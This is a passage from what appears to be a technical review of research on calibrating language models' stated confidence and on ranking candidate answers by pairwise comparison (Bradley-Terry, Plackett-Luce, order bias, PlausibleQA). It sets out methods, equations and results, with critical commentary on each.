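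Copying the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. Blocking the last token's access to the question and answer made little difference. The model therefore seems to form an assessment as it finishes answering, store it and retrieve it when asked. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, and the reasoning model Magistral Small 24B mostly did too. Magistral's reasoning text also carried the information, however, so disrupting the line break alone had little effect.

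The stored assessment contains information beyond the answer's token probability. Six measures based on token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the line-break activations explained 38%. The stated rating still predicted correctness less well than length-adjusted token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

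Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked why a model's stated confidence diverges from its accuracy. They used open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and started with a prompt that requested only an answer. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and recorded the share that were right. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations just before it began to answer, to predict that share. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80.

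Miao and Ungar used a different prompt to have the model rate its confidence without solving the problem, and trained a second probe to predict the rating. On new questions, the accuracy probe explained 55% of the variation in its target, and the confidence probe explained 85%. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

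Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles, so this result means the probes are about as unrelated as random directions. Their predictions can still be related, because the activations they use as input can be correlated. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared groups of ten directions, and again found little more overlap than between random groups.

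The relationship also depended on the method and the prompt. When they found each direction by subtracting average activations instead, the similarity reached +0.26. When they prompted the model for both a confidence and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Written reasoning cannot have caused this change, which they call "reasoning contamination", because the prompt put the confidence first and they recorded the activations before the model wrote anything. Preparing to solve the problem might have caused it.

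To test whether the confidence direction controls the number, they posed each question with 11 instructions that encouraged different levels of confidence. They subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings on the same question, then averaged the differences over many questions. The result is a steering vector *v*, which they added to the activations *h* as the model wrote its rating:

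$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

On MATH, a set of competition problems, raising α from −0.75 to 0.75 increased Mistral-7B's average stated confidence from 23% to 99%. Without steering, the average was 65%.

The correction combines the probe and the vector:

1. The accuracy probe estimates the chance that the model will solve the question, and a conversion fitted on other questions adjusts the estimate.
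2. A curve fitted on those other questions gives the steering strength that produces this confidence on average.
3. The model rates its confidence 50 times with that steering, and the average is the final number.

| Model (MATH) | ECE before steering | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The confidence estimate comes mostly from the probe, since steering only makes the model write roughly the number the probe supplied. The comparison does not include the probe's own estimate, so it is unclear whether steering adds anything beyond a change of format. The number also applies to the question rather than to any particular answer, because the probe runs before the model answers. It could not score Adams lower than Jefferson as the third US president, although it could indicate that the model often gets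 that question wrong.

### Circuits that raise the number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They had two 3-billion-parameter models answer questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, they replaced it with the right one and looked for cases in which the model's tendency to give high numbers fell sharply. They then traced which connections in the model accounted for the difference.

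A small part of each network accounted for most of the preference for high numbers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 3,000 most important of about 528,000 connections reproduced more than 70% of the effect, and removing them eliminated 75% to 79% of it. The important components were mostly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across different sets of questions.

However, the circuit responds to whether an answer is the one the model chose, not whether it is true. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's wrong answer with the right one, their measure of confidence fell by 8.50. It fell by 7.71 when they used a different plausible wrong answer, and by 8.68 when they used an unrelated phrase of similar length.

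Weakening the circuit improved calibration on PopQA, a set of short factual questions without answer options. Llama-3.2-3B's ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.063 at one steering strength and to 0.020 at a slightly higher one. But the Brier score rose from 0.146 to 0.161 between those two strengths, so the stronger setting probably removed useful differences in confidence between answers. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert stated confidence into probability, reached an ECE of 0.008 without changing the model's internals. It needs questions with known answers, but it beat the best steering result in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues reported, so the circuit is more useful for explaining stated confidence than for correcting it.

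### Why preference training pushes numbers up

A base model has learned only to predict text. Companies then train it to follow instructions, and usually also to produce responses that people prefer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after this further training. Each model judged all four options separately for questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A model that gave every option 100% would have an ECE of 0.75, since three of the four are wrong. The table shows the ECE of the three larger models.

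| Model | P(True), base | P(True), after training | Stated percentage, base | Stated percentage, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.113 | 0.173 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.194 | 0.404 | 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.318 | 0.521 | 0.677 |

Training made both P(True) and the stated percentages worse, but the stated percentages were already poor in the base models. The low errors for P(True) can be misleading, because giving every option 25% would produce an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. Gemma's base model had a Brier score of 0.180, only slightly better than that, so its P(True) carried little information. Llama's base model scored much better, at 0.099.

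In the trained models, presenting an answer as the model's own rather than the user's raised stated confidence by 18 percentage points on average, though by only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a more specific cause. In one common form of preference training, a reward model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Leng and colleagues took pairs of identical responses and added a stated confidence of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher score, even when people had rejected the response. A language model trained on such scores is therefore rewarded for stating high confidence, whatever its answer.

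They tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred responses and low confidence on rejected ones. The other removes the confidence statement, scores the response alone as *r̂*, and adjusts the reward according to the stated confidence *s*:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here *r̄* is a running average of past rewards. High confidence therefore raises the reward for a response that is better than average and lowers it for one that is worse. Both remedies lowered ECE without a general loss of accuracy. But they use a reward model's score as a stand-in for truth, so a plausible false answer can still receive a bonus for high confidence.

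Direct preference optimisation trains on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that it rewards a widening gap between the two responses' probabilities, rather than probabilities that match how often a response is right. Such training can also make a model worse at checking its answers. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model flagged 67.8% of its own errors before the training and about 45% afterwards.

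### Rewards for accurate confidence

Reasoning models usually go through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the model's stated confidence, whether 10% or 99%, doesn't affect the reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that overconfidence is a structural result of this reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty in a method they call RLCR. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

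$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

For an answer with a true chance *p* of being right, the expected reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is therefore highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states a confidence *q* equal to *p*, the probability that the answer is right. The correctness term matters because a model trained on the Brier penalty alone could avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Under RLCR, that answer earns 0, while an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, earns 0.36 on average.

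Some proper scoring rules would still encourage deliberate errors. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier penalty, the honest 60% answer would earn 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, less than the deliberate error. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works for proper rules whose penalties have a suitable upper limit.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Some prompts lacked the relevant paragraphs, so the model often had reason to be unsure. The last two columns average results over six other test sets, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

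| Source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness reward, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
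| Correctness reward, second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with little loss of accuracy. On other questions the error was still large, at 0.21. The reward had more effect than having the model write out an analysis of its uncertainty. Adding the analysis to the model trained only for correctness lowered its HotpotQA error from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's error rose from 0.03 to only 0.09 when the analysis was removed.

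ConfTuner uses the same scoring rule without reinforcement learning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, take the probability *q_i* that the model assigns to each possible confidence from 0 to 100 and minimise the expected Brier score:

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(z - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

If a model gives "90" a probability of 0.9 and "20" a probability of 0.1, and its answer is wrong, the loss is 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.733. RLCR learns only from the numbers that the model happens to write, whereas this loss covers all of them at once. ConfTuner needed 2,000 training questions and four minutes on four graphics processors. These averages cover HotpotQA and four other sets:

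| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

ConfTuner takes much less compute than RLCR, but RLCR also trains the model to give better answers. Their error figures don't show which method calibrates better, because the starting models, training sets and test questions differ.

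### Starting from a few high values

Both methods have trouble if a model almost never writes a low number. Wang and colleagues sampled responses from three open reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5, although many answers were wrong. They call this starting distribution the confidence prior. Reinforcement learning changes it slowly because the push on each number depends on how often the model writes that number:

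$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Here *π_i* is the probability of writing confidence *i*, *η_i* is the model's raw score for it, *u_i* is its expected reward and *J* is the average reward. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model writes "90%" with probability 0.99 and "50%" with probability 0.01. The gradient for the raw score of "50%" is about 0.0016. If the model wrote each number half the time, the gradient would be 0.04, or 25 times as large. ConfTuner's loss has a gradient of the same form, so scoring every number at once removes the randomness of sampling, but the gradient is still small for a better confidence that the model rarely writes.

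As a result, confidence barely changes with difficulty. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. RLCR was still useful. Although AUROC did not rise during the training run, the trained model averaged 0.824 on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 0.719 for the original model.

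*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), a study of Gemma 3 4B, shows how easily training data can reinforce high confidence. Cacioli preregistered the method and decision rules, planning to sample ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and train the model to state a confidence based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli calls this count self-consistency, but it relies on the answer key, so ten identical wrong answers get a target of only 5%.

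Under the plan, training used only the 1,107 questions for which the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. This filter also removed nearly every example of low confidence. After training, the model stated high confidence on almost every question. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered rules, these results required stopping.

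Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, a step the registered plan had not included. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. But nearly every confidence was now either 5% or 95%. The model was right 22.3% of the time at 5% and 77.1% at 95%, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but was far too extreme. Accuracy was again low, at 49.7%. It had fallen just as far with the filter, so learning from wrong answers cannot be the whole explanation. This result comes from one model and one training run, and nobody has yet repeated it under a registered plan.

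Wang and colleagues' CalibSFT avoids several of these problems by adding a round of training before reinforcement learning. Each response's target confidence is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's own result, counting a right answer as 100% and a wrong one as 0%. If a model solves a question 60% of the time, its right responses get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%, which still average 60% across all its responses. The training set has equal numbers of responses at each target value, and the model is trained only on the stated confidence in wrong responses, not on their reasoning. Starting RLCR from this model lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions, with slightly higher accuracy on both. AUROC on the general questions rose only from 0.694 to 0.713.

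### Missing knowledge or poor reporting

In the open models that researchers have tested, much of the error in stated confidence comes from failing to report information the model already has about whether its answers are correct. Before any further training, Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while a linear probe on its last layer reached 0.805. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the stated confidence of the model trained only for correctness distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, but its answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72. Training on a few thousand examples can also improve stated confidence considerably, which would be surprising if the model had no such information to draw on.

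Miao and Ungar overstate the case when they describe the problem as a failure of readout, not a lack of knowledge. Probes are trained on answer keys, so they may pick up signs of a hard question that the model has never used to judge an answer. They are also far from perfect, and the probe in the RLCR experiment reached only 0.55. Signs that a question is hard also don't show that a particular answer is wrong. A model that firmly associates John Adams with the third presidency may have no internal signal that this is an error, and better reporting would then lower its confidence only if it had learned that it often errs on such questions.

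The evidence on larger models is limited. The comparison before and after training includes models of up to 70 billion parameters, and the work on timing includes models of up to 27 billion, but the probe, circuit and training results come from models of 8 billion or fewer. Probing and steering require access to a model's internals, so outside researchers cannot repeat them on closed models. In the closest result for a closed model, a ConfTuner model based on Llama-3.1-8B scored GPT-4o's answers with an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. A small model can therefore help to estimate when a larger one will be wrong, but this result does not show whether GPT-4o's internals contained the same information without its stated confidence reflecting it.

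## Comparing candidate answers in pairs and ranking them

Comparing candidates in pairs can break ties between their individual scores, and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results estimates each candidate's strength.

### From pairs to wins

Three candidates, A, B and C, make three pairs. The model sees the question with one pair at a time and picks an answer. Each pair goes in both orders, A then B and B then A, because models often favour an answer for its position in the prompt. Repeating the comparisons shows how firm a preference is, provided that the replies vary at all. Suppose each pair gets five comparisons in each order, and one reply is unreadable:

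- A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons.
- B beats C in 6 of 10.
- A beats C in 7 of 9.

A has 14 wins, B has 9 and C has 6. Counting wins is enough to rank the candidates if every pair has been compared about equally often. When candidates have been compared against different opponents, a win over a strong one should count for more, and the Bradley-Terry model accounts for that.

### Fitting strengths to the wins

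The Bradley-Terry model gives each candidate a positive strength *θ* and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* to

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i+\theta_j} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}, \qquad s_i = \log\theta_i$$

The second form uses scores *s*, the logarithms of the strengths. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded results most likely. If *w_ij* is the number of times *i* beat *j*, they are the ones that maximise the log-likelihood:

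$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}\,\log\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i+\theta_j}$$

In the example, strengths of 3.5, 1.5 and 1 fit exactly. A should beat B with probability 3.5/5 = 0.7, B should beat C with probability 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, and A should beat C with probability 3.5/4.5 = 7/9. The log-likelihood is −17.6, compared with −20.1 if all three strengths were equal.

A computer can find these strengths by repeating a simple update, which Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, use to rank language models as judges:

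$$\theta_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j} n_{ij}/(\theta_i+\theta_j)}$$

Here *w_i* is the candidate's total number of wins and *n_ij* is the number of comparisons between *i* and *j*. If every candidate starts at 1, the first round gives 1.47, 0.90 and 0.63, and further rounds bring the ratios to 3.5 : 1.5 : 1. The update then changes nothing; for A, it gives 14/(10/5 + 9/4.5) = 3.5.

The fit is exact only because the three results have consistent odds. A's odds of beating B are 7 to 3 and B's odds of beating C are 6 to 4, so the model requires A's odds of beating C to be 7/3 × 6/4 = 3.5, which is the observed 7 to 2. If A had beaten C in only 5 of 9 comparisons, no strengths could have matched all three results, and the fit would have been approximate. Even when the fit is exact, the results may be due to chance. If A and B were evenly matched, A would still win 7 or more of ten comparisons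 17% of the time.

### Only the ratios count

Doubling every strength doesn't change any predicted result, so the data can determine only the ratios between strengths. The usual convention is to divide each strength by the total, here 6, which gives shares of 0.58 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.17 for C.

These shares would be the same even if all three answers were wrong. Suppose the question is who the third US president was, and the candidates are Adams, Monroe and Washington. If Adams gets A's results, his share is 58%. If Jefferson is then added with a strength of 14, he should beat Adams in 80% of comparisons, and Adams's share drops to 17.5%, although the first three comparisons have not changed. A share therefore depends on which other answers are on the list, and is not yet a probability of being correct.

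### A candidate that never loses

If one candidate wins every comparison, the fit has no finite solution. Suppose A beats B in all ten of their comparisons. A predicted win rate of 99% fits that record better than 90% does, and 99.9% fits better still, so A's estimated strength keeps growing and its share approaches 100%, which is more certainty than ten comparisons can justify. The same problem arises whenever the candidates split into two groups and one group wins every comparison between the groups.

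Regularisation repairs the fit by subtracting a penalty for extreme scores:

$$\ell(s) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i^2$$

As the scores move apart, the gain in likelihood shrinks towards zero while the penalty keeps growing, so the best scores are finite. However, they now depend on *λ*, which the researcher chooses. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), which compares candidate programs in pairs to choose one, sets *λ* to 0.01, so ten wins out of ten give A a share of 99.7%. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (Fathullah and Gales, 2025) starts with a bell-curve prior on each score that is equivalent to *λ* = 1, and the same ten wins would then give A 89%. Both values rank A first, but anyone who wants to use the share itself, and not just the ranking, should check how much of it comes from the penalty.

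### From pairs to full rankings

A model can also put all the candidates in order in one reply. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to such rankings by treating them as a series of choices. The first place goes to a candidate with probability equal to its share of the total strength, the second place goes to one of the rest in the same way, and so on. For a ranking in which candidate *r_k* comes in place *k*:

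$$P(r_1 \succ r_2 \succ \dots \succ r_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\theta_{r_k}}{\sum_{m=k}^{n}\theta_{r_m}}$$

With the strengths from the example, the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 3.5/6 × 1.5/2.5 = 0.35. The reverse order has a probability of 1/6 × 1.5/5 = 0.05. Adding up the probabilities of the three rankings that put A above B gives 0.7, as before. A's share of 0.58 is the probability that it ranks first. With only two candidates, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

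Both models assume that adding a candidate doesn't change the ratio between the shares of any two others. Duplicates break this assumption. If "Jefferson" and "Thomas Jefferson" are separate candidates, each with a strength of 3.5, and their rivals have strengths of 1.5 and 1, their combined share is 74% instead of the 58% that a single entry would get. Different wordings of the same answer therefore need to be merged before fitting either model.

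### Order bias

Errors in individual comparisons make the win counts less reliable. *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (Li, 2025) tested six models on 100 texts of each of five types. Each model compared every pair of texts in both orders to choose the better one. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which swapping the order changed the winner, and Li's estimates of how often a single comparison was wrong.

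| Model | Abstracts, winner changed | Abstracts, estimated error | Poems, winner changed | Poems, estimated error | Made-up words, winner changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 32% | 9.0% | 39% | 13.0% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 6.0% | 14% | 4.0% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 46% | 14.5% | 28% | 8.5% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 33.5% | 48% | 16.5% | 97% |
| Grok 3 mini | 22% | 7.0% | 13% | 4.0% | 53% |
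| Qwen2.5 72B | 20% | 4.5% | 11% | 2.5% | 99.9% |

In the last column, a tie is a reasonable result because neither of two paragraphs of made-up words is better. A model that always picks the same position produces a tie, since each paragraph wins once when the order is swapped. The change of winner in 77% of pairs of scientific abstracts is more worrying, because most of those comparisons give no information about which abstract is better.

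The estimated error rates are probably too low. If each comparison were wrong independently with probability *ε*, swapping the order of the two texts would change the winner in 2*ε*(1 − *ε*) of pairs. For GPT-4.1 mini on poems, the estimated error rate was 13%, so the winner should have changed in 23% of pairs, but it changed in 39%. Li had no correct answers to check against and inferred the errors from how evenly the texts' win totals were spread. A model that always preferred the longer text would therefore appear to make no errors. The estimates also shifted by more than a third on average when Li changed the prompt, for example by translating it into Chinese.

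Repeating a comparison doesn't remove this kind of bias. In three runs of GPT-4.1 mini on the poems, the percentage of changed winners was 39.01, 38.95 and 39.03. Researchers instead handle order in several ways:

- Averaging: if the model gives A a 90% chance of winning when A comes first and 60% when A comes second, A gets 75%.
- Requiring agreement: a preference counts only if it survives the swap, and otherwise a coin toss decides.
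- Randomising: each comparison uses one order, chosen at random, which halves the number of calls but adds noise.
- Modelling the bias: the fit includes a "home advantage" for one position, by replacing *s_i* − *s_j* with *s_i* − *s_j* − Δ and estimating Δ along with the scores.

Using a single home-advantage term assumes that position bias is equally strong for every pair. Position may matter more when two answers are close, so comparing each pair in both orders is safer if the extra model calls are practical.

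### Cycles and unequal judges

Even without order bias, a model's comparisons may place A above B, B above C and C above A. No ranking can agree with all three results. If the winner of each comparison were random, a quarter of triples would form such a cycle.

*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured cycles in the judgements of eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. When the models judged how engaging chatbot replies were, the average cycle rate was 0.44. Each conversation had six replies, so with one winner per pair, at most 8 of the 20 possible triples (0.40) can be cycles. The reported rate is higher than that, so it probably also counts contradictions between the two orders in which each pair was shown. Either way, the judgements were far from a consistent ranking.

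Bradley-Terry still returns strengths when there are cycles, so the output alone doesn't reveal the problem. It also treats every judge as equally reliable if several models do the comparing. Qian and colleagues address this in an extension called BT-sigma, which gives each judge *k* its own value *σ_k*:

$$P_k(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)/\sigma_k}}$$

A judge with a small *σ_k* separates the candidates sharply and consistently. If a judge with *σ_k* = 1 prefers A to B 70% of the time, one with *σ_k* = 2 should prefer A only 60% of the time. The fit estimates the scores and the *σ_k* values together from the comparisons, without human labels, and gives noisier judges less influence on the ranking.

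The researchers compared the resulting rankings with human ratings on SummEval, a set of 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each. The correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings, was 0.452 when they averaged the judges' probabilities, 0.494 with ordinary Bradley-Terry and 0.505 with BT-sigma. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504, so the panel's advantage is that nobody needs to know in advance which judge is best.

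BT-sigma measures consistency rather than accuracy, so if most judges consistently prefer the more famous name, their shared mistake stays in the ranking and may even gain weight. BT-sigma also can't help when there is only one judge, because changing *σ* then only rescales all the scores.

### Are pairs easier to judge?

The best-known argument for pairwise comparison is that choosing the better of two answers is easier than deciding whether one answer is good. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of programs written for olympiad problems, where one program in each pair had passed the official tests and the other had failed. The model was correct about both programs in 59.2% of pairs when it judged each one alone, and it picked the right program in 86.2% of pairs when it compared the two directly.

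The gap of 27 percentage points exaggerates the advantage of comparing the programs directly, because random guessing would judge both programs correctly 25% of the time but order the pair correctly 50% of the time. A fairer comparison uses the separate verdicts to order the programs, with a coin toss when both get the same verdict. The model accepted 96.4% of the correct programs and rejected 62.2% of the incorrect ones, so this method would pick the correct program 79.3% of the time, the average of the two figures. That reduces the advantage of direct comparison to about 7 points. Scores finer than "yes" or "no" might reduce it further, because most ties came from the model accepting both programs.

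Programs also differ from factual answers such as "John Adams" because they contain logic that a reader can check for mistakes, and a second program may draw attention to a mistake. On 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, repeated rounds of comparing and rewriting lowered the accuracy of the top-ranked answer from 58.5% to 54.3%, while accuracy by majority vote rose by 3.1 points. The drop is only three or four questions, so it is weak evidence of harm, but it gives no reason to expect the gains on programs to carry over to factual answers.

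The wording of the comparison matters too. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, had GPT-5.2 write eight solutions to each of 150 competition mathematics problems and used a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, to choose one:

| Method of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 66.0% |
| Pairs, "which is better?", five votes | 69.3% |
| Each solution alone, approval on five aspects | 78.0% |
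| Pairs, preference on five aspects | 82.7% |

Comparing solutions in pairs worked better than judging each one alone, by almost 5 points, when the judge considered the same specific aspects in both cases, such as logical soundness. But asking a general question about which solution was better worked worse than judging each solution alone on specific aspects.

Pairwise verdicts also don't record how far apart two candidates are. A pair that would score 9 and 8 out of 10 produces the same result as one that would score 9 and 2, or 3 and 2. Tang and colleagues gave 21 models pairs of conversations, with a deliberate flaw in one conversation of each pair. On a sample of 100 pairs, the models also scored each conversation separately from 1 to 10. The average gap between good and flawed conversations was more than 4 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and less than 1 point for the three weakest models.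 Ranking the 21 models by their pairwise verdicts and by their separate scores gave similar but not identical orders, with a correlation of 0.81.

Repeating the comparison or using the judge's token probabilities can recover some of the lost information about how strongly the judge prefers one answer, since a narrow preference should win less often than a strong one. Neither method shows how good either answer is on its own. In the prompt that Zhou and colleagues used, the judge must choose the program that needs fewer changes if both look wrong, so a win may mean only that one program is less broken than the other.

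### The number of calls

For *n* candidates there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and asking in both orders takes *n*(*n* − 1) calls to the model. Repeating everything five times multiplies that by five. Sixteen candidates already need 240 calls for each question without any repeats. The table shows how far other designs reduce the number:

| Design | Calls for *n* candidates | *n* = 8 | *n* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
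| Every pair, both orders | *n*(*n* − 1) | 56 | 240 |
| Swiss tournament, log₂ *n* rounds, both orders | *n* log₂ *n* | 24 | 64 |
| Double elimination, both orders | up to 4*n* − 2 | 30 | 62 |
| Four random opponents each, one order | 2*n* | 16 | 32 |
| Knockout, both orders | 2(*n* − 1) | 14 | 30 |

In a knockout, the losing answer in each match drops out. Double elimination removes an answer after its second loss, and a Swiss tournament keeps every answer in and pairs those with similar records.

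Another approach is to choose each comparison based on the results of earlier ones. Fathullah and Gales pick the pair whose current order is most likely to be wrong, given how close the two scores are and how uncertain the gap is. Using a 3-billion-parameter model to rank 16 summaries, they needed 18 to 28 of the 240 comparisons, depending on the quality being judged, to reach 90% of the full set's correlation with human ratings. An earlier selection rule needed 30 to 83. However, the comparisons can no longer all run at the same time.

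Knockouts need the fewest matches, but one bad result can eliminate the right answer. In Guan and Du's experiments, a correct solution won 78.4% to 92.3% of its matches against wrong ones, depending on the model and task. At those rates, a single correct candidate among eight has a 48% to 79% chance of winning the three matches in a row it needs. Using double elimination or a Swiss format made little difference in their tests. Changing the draw also made little difference, which they attribute to most problems having several correct solutions, so that losing one did little harm. A list of distinct factual answers usually has only one correct entry, so an early upset does much more harm.

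A knockout also estimates strengths poorly. The champion wins every match, so an unregularised Bradley-Terry fit gives it infinite strength, and half of the other candidates play at most once. A knockout can choose an answer with few comparisons, but giving every candidate a graded score requires a design in which the leading candidates also lose some comparisons.

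## Refining plausibility scores with pairwise comparisons in PlausibleQA

Mozafari and colleagues scored the wrong answers in PlausibleQA twice. A model first rated all ten candidates for a question in one prompt, then compared every pair in both orders. The comparison scores give a believable ordering of wrong answers, but it is much less clear that they improve on the single-prompt scores.

### Building the dataset

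The questions come from the test sets of TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and WebQuestions, which together have 16,995 questions. Mozafari and colleagues trained a classifier to sort these by the kind of answer they need, dropped the ones that call for a description, and drew a sample of 10,000, stratified by kind, from the remaining 15,812. People are the most common kind of answer, followed by places.

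Llama 3.3 70B then wrote ten candidate answers for each question, all meant to be wrong. In the same reply, it gave each candidate a listwise score between 0 and 100, with a justification. If two candidates meant nearly the same thing, a score was out of range, or the list did not have exactly ten candidates, the pipeline raised the sampling temperature by 0.1, which makes the output more varied, and ran the prompt again.

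The prompt includes the correct answer but tells the model to assume it doesn't know that answer and to leave it off the list. Mozafari and colleagues excluded the correct answer because a model that lists it tends to give it a score of nearly 100 and the other answers lower scores. *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) illustrates this with a question about the most popular attraction in Alaska. When the list included the official answer, Denali National Park, it scored 100 and the scores of the other answers dropped sharply.

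However, the correct answer is still in the prompt, and the model may score candidates by how closely they resemble it. After reading that the third US president was Thomas Jefferson, a model might favour Monroe and Washington, who were also Virginians, over Adams, who was not. Someone who didn't know the answer would have no reason to prefer Virginians. The published prompts also work only for questions whose correct answer is already known.

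None of the filters checks that the candidates are wrong. The 2026 paper uses nearly the same prompt, and one of its Natural Questions items asks about the types of skiing at the 2018 Winter Olympics. The official answer is freestyle skiing, so the candidates alpine skiing, cross-country and ski jumping were treated as wrong, although all three were events at those Games.

### From verdicts to scores

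Mozafari and colleagues gave the model two candidate answers at a time and had it choose which was more likely to be correct. They again included the correct answer in the prompt and told the model to treat that answer as unknown. They ran each comparison three times and kept the majority choice. The 900,000 comparisons therefore took 2.7 million calls, or 270 per question, while the listwise scores needed one successful call per question.

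PlausibleQA converts the pairwise verdicts into scores with a Bradley-Terry fit, a Plackett-Luce fit, and a second Plackett-Luce fit that starts from the listwise scores. The experiments use this last version, called Initialized Plackett-Luce. The table shows how well each set of scores agrees with the listwise scores. Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the candidates, while Pearson's uses the scores themselves. The KL divergence would be 0 if both sets gave every candidate the same share of the total.

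| Fit | Spearman | Pearson | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.34 |
| Plackett-Luce | 0.62 | 0.64 | 1.17 |
| Plackett-Luce, started from listwise scores | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.16 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that starting from the listwise scores makes the result more accurate. But the table measures only agreement between two scores from the same model, which was given the correct answer both times and could have made the same mistakes twice. Agreement with the listwise scores also can't show that refinement improves them, because leaving them unchanged would give perfect agreement.

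### Are the pairwise scores finer?

The other argument for the pairwise comparisons is that they give more precise scores. These scores have decimals instead of being multiples of five, and Mozafari and colleagues take the decimals to reflect subtle differences in plausibility.

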